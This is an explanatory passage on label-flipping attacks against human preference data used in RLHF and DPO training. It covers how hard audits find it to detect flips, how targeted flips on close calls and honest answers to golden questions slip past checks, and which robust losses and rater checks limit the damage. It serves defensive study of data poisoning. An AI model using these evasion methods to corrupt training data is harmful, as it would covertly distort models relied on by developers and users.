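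Developers use these choices in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score r_A and r_B, the model takes the probability that a rater prefers A to be

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the model's probability of giving it has changed since this training began. With either method, a flipped pair pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

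### How often honest raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers. Raters favoured different answers on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as answer length or an unclear prompt, so most were not mistakes.

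An audit compares one new judgement with one recorded label, and the two disagree at rates mostly between 20% and 45%. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs, above the 60% to 75% range it gives for comparison. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowd workers to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them.

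Some published agreement scores look much better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89, where 1 is perfect. They calculated it after discarding outlying ratings and the pairs with the largest disagreements, so it can't serve as the baseline for auditing raw labels.

### The audit at 30% disagreement

Suppose an auditor normally disagrees with 30% of the recorded choices, and an attacker flips 5% of them at random. Some flips create a disagreement and others remove one:

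0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.32.

The disagreement rate rises by only two points. By the formula used for the spam audit, 90% power with a 5% false alarm rate takes

n = [(1.645 × 0.4583 + 1.282 × 0.4665) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,570 comparisons.

The spam filter needed about 175 labels. In general, flipping labels at rate η raises a disagreement rate of *d* by (1 − 2*d*)η, so the signal approaches zero as *d* approaches one half.

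| Flip rate η | Labels to check, *d* = 3% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 30% | *d* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,180 | 38,400 | 113,000 | 514,000 |
| 5% | 175 | 1,590 | 4,570 | 20,600 |
| 10% | 56 | 410 | 1,160 | 5,170 |
| 20% | 19 | 110 | 300 | 1,300 |

At the 43.9% disagreement Wu measured, detecting a 5% flip rate would take about 57,000 comparisons, more than a third of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs.

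Language models could do that much checking cheaply. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three models each agreed with people about 70% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. If a model checked all 160,800 pairs, chance would move the disagreement rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The hard part would be knowing the normal disagreement rate to within two points. One of the three models chose the second answer more than 60% of the time, although the answers were in random order.

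Asking the original raters to confirm their choices is unlikely to reveal flipped labels. Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps.

Software can't reliably pick out individual flips either. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a limit on the accuracy of a detector that is given the exact split in people's preferences on a pair but only one recorded choice. If 70% of people prefer one answer and the prior chance of a flip is 50%, the detector is wrong at least 30% of the time. Adding more pairs doesn't lower this minimum error rate, because each pair still has only one label.

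### Damage from random flips

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to write summaries and hold conversations. They used a larger reward model to produce the correct labels and to measure the win rate, which is the share of the trained model's answers that beat the starting model's. When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were flipped, and made it worse only at 50%.

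Luo and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 19,852 comparisons. They compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. Its win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

Reward models also lose accuracy gradually. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% random label noise. Wu flipped HH-RLHF labels at random and trained a small reward model with 86 million parameters on them. Its accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of about 16%, compared with about 33% for a model with two billion parameters.

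Wu treats the shrinking gap as a loss of signal that accuracy does not reflect. Part of the shrinkage is harmless, since a model trained on contradictory labels should be less confident even when it still ranks the answers correctly. But the accuracy figures understate the damage, because the test labels are noisy too. If two raters disagree on 37% of pairs, as Wu cites for this dataset, and the split in people's preferences is similar for every pair, each rater picks the less popular answer about a quarter of the time. The measured drop in accuracy would then be about half the true drop, so a measured drop of 4.5 points would correspond to a true drop of roughly nine.

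The same effect makes the accuracy test a weaker check. With 30% disagreement, detecting a fall in true accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 1,500 test comparisons, compared with 220 for the spam filter. The reward model's own scores can't replace this test. Wu used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels flipped gave its selections steadily higher scores as the number of answers grew, but they were no better than random ones.

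### Targeted and chosen flips

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, could make a language model mention a chosen subject in a favourable or unfavourable light by adding poisoned pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the dataset. These were additions, so the figures aren't flip rates. They do suggest that a targeted attack can work at shares where a random audit of preference data is nearly useless. (The 250 documents that were enough for a triggered fault in pretraining made up a far smaller share.)

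Published attacks may also use more flips than they need. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of flips needed to steer a model to a given target. It also shows that an existing set of flips can often be reduced without losing its effect, especially when the reward model uses few features compared with the number of preference pairs.

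When an attack aims to lower overall performance, the choice of pairs seems to matter a great deal. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the clearest preferences or the closest calls. Flipping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the close calls nearly destroyed it in both models. In the smaller model, flipping close calls changed 40% of its choices on test pairs, compared with 20% for random flips at the same rate. Wu suggests that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. This result has serious consequences for audits, so other researchers need to repeat it on larger models.

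Suppose honest raters split 60 to 40 on the close calls, so that two of them disagree 48% of the time. If an attacker flips every recorded label on the close calls, an auditor will disagree with 52% of those labels. Because close calls are 30% of the data, overall disagreement rises by only 1.2 points, and an audit would need about 12,600 comparisons to detect the change. Flipping 30% of the labels in this way is therefore harder to detect than flipping 5% at random.

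### Losses that allow for flips

Some training methods assume that a known share ε of the labels is wrong. Let L be the usual penalty for a recorded choice and L′ the penalty if the two answers were swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO) trains on (1 − ε)L + εL′, which stops the model from becoming too confident. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a different correction, rDPO:

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

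If each label is flipped with probability ε, this equals, on average, the penalty on the correct labels. Newer methods treat each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each pair's label is right or flipped, or whether the pair is a tie. Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means the label is trusted, 0.5 means it is ignored and 0 means it is reversed. The weight falls when the partly trained model strongly contradicts the label. The table shows the methods' win rates against DPO trained on unflipped labels.

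| Method | η = 0% | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The evidence for rDPO is fairly consistent, since *Provably Robust DPO* also found it better than DPO and cDPO. The evidence for cDPO is mixed. The method did worse than plain DPO here, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found it moderately resilient. In practice the developer wouldn't know what ε to use for either method, because they wouldn't know how many labels an attacker had flipped.

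PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their quality without finding most of the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would have by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so much of their advantage probably comes from handling ordinary disagreement in the labels better. A developer could use either method to limit the damage from an attack, but not to detect one.

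All these win rates are for random flips. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied flips chosen by an attacker, using a simple model with fixed features. In such a model, a flip's effect on the training gradient depends only on how much the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate it for every pair before training. Their defence deletes the pairs whose flips could do the most harm.

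When 30% of 160,000 labels were flipped, the defence reduced the divergence between the trained model and a clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. The attacker in that test had flipped the same pairs that the defence deletes. Against an attacker steering the model towards a particular target, deletion reduced the divergence by only 9% beyond what a standard penalty achieved. At lower flip rates, deleting good data could do more harm than the attack.

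### Checking the raters

Collecting several ratings per pair limits what one dishonest rater can do. If two honest raters disagree 30% of the time and the majority of three decides, the third rater's vote decides the label on only 30% of pairs. A dishonest third rater who always votes for the less popular answer changes at most about 25% of the labels. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair and kept the three that agreed best, which would often remove a lone dishonest vote, but they didn't test this against deliberate flips.

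However, adding raters is a poor way to improve an audit. Using panels of three auditors reduces the number of pairs needed to detect a 5% flip rate from 4,570 to about 2,380, but raises the number of judgements to about 7,100.

Checking each rater separately is more efficient. If one of five contractors flips a quarter of their labels, auditors would disagree with that contractor 40% of the time instead of 30%. Auditing about 290 comparisons from each contractor, or 1,430 in total, would have a 90% chance of detecting this, with an overall false alarm rate of about 5%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from conflicting judgements and gives unreliable raters less weight in training. This helps only while most raters are honest.

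Developers sometimes repeat a question to the same rater, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recommends because expert checks of preference data need so many samples. This catches people who click at random but misses anyone who deliberately picks the worse answer every time, because their answers are consistent. Removing inconsistent raters can also change the data more than an attack would. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing them reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

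Comparisons with known answers avoid most ordinary disagreement. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave 90 crowd workers nine comparisons each, two of them with known answers. For half the workers, those two looked like the rest. In this half, workers who answered both correctly were right on 92.2% of the other comparisons, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller (90.3% compared with 83.3%) when the two known-answer comparisons contained an obvious instruction to pick a certain answer.

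If honest raters are wrong on 8% of such questions, about 40 of them per contractor could replace the 290 ordinary comparisons. But Liu and colleagues tested for carelessness, and an attacker can pass that test by answering clear questions honestly and flipping labels only on close comparisons.

### Whether general damage still gives itself away

An attack that makes preference labels worthless is still easy to detect. If two raters disagree on 30% of pairs, and opinion is split similarly on every pair, each rater picks the more popular answer about 82% of the time. To reduce the share of labels favoring that answer to 50%, an attacker must flip about 32% of all labels. An auditor would then disagree with half of the labels instead of 30%, and about 50 comparisons would be enough to notice.

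Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, marked the wrong answer as preferred in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Randomly flipping 10% of the labels made Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly but measurably worse, and an audit would need over 1,100 comparisons and an accurate baseline to detect the flips. If Wu's result for close calls holds in larger models, an audit of the labels could miss even tampering that causes severe damage. The rule that general damage requires conspicuous tampering is therefore much weaker for preference data than for spam labels. A developer is more likely to notice severe damage by testing the trained model on comparisons where careful raters almost all agree.
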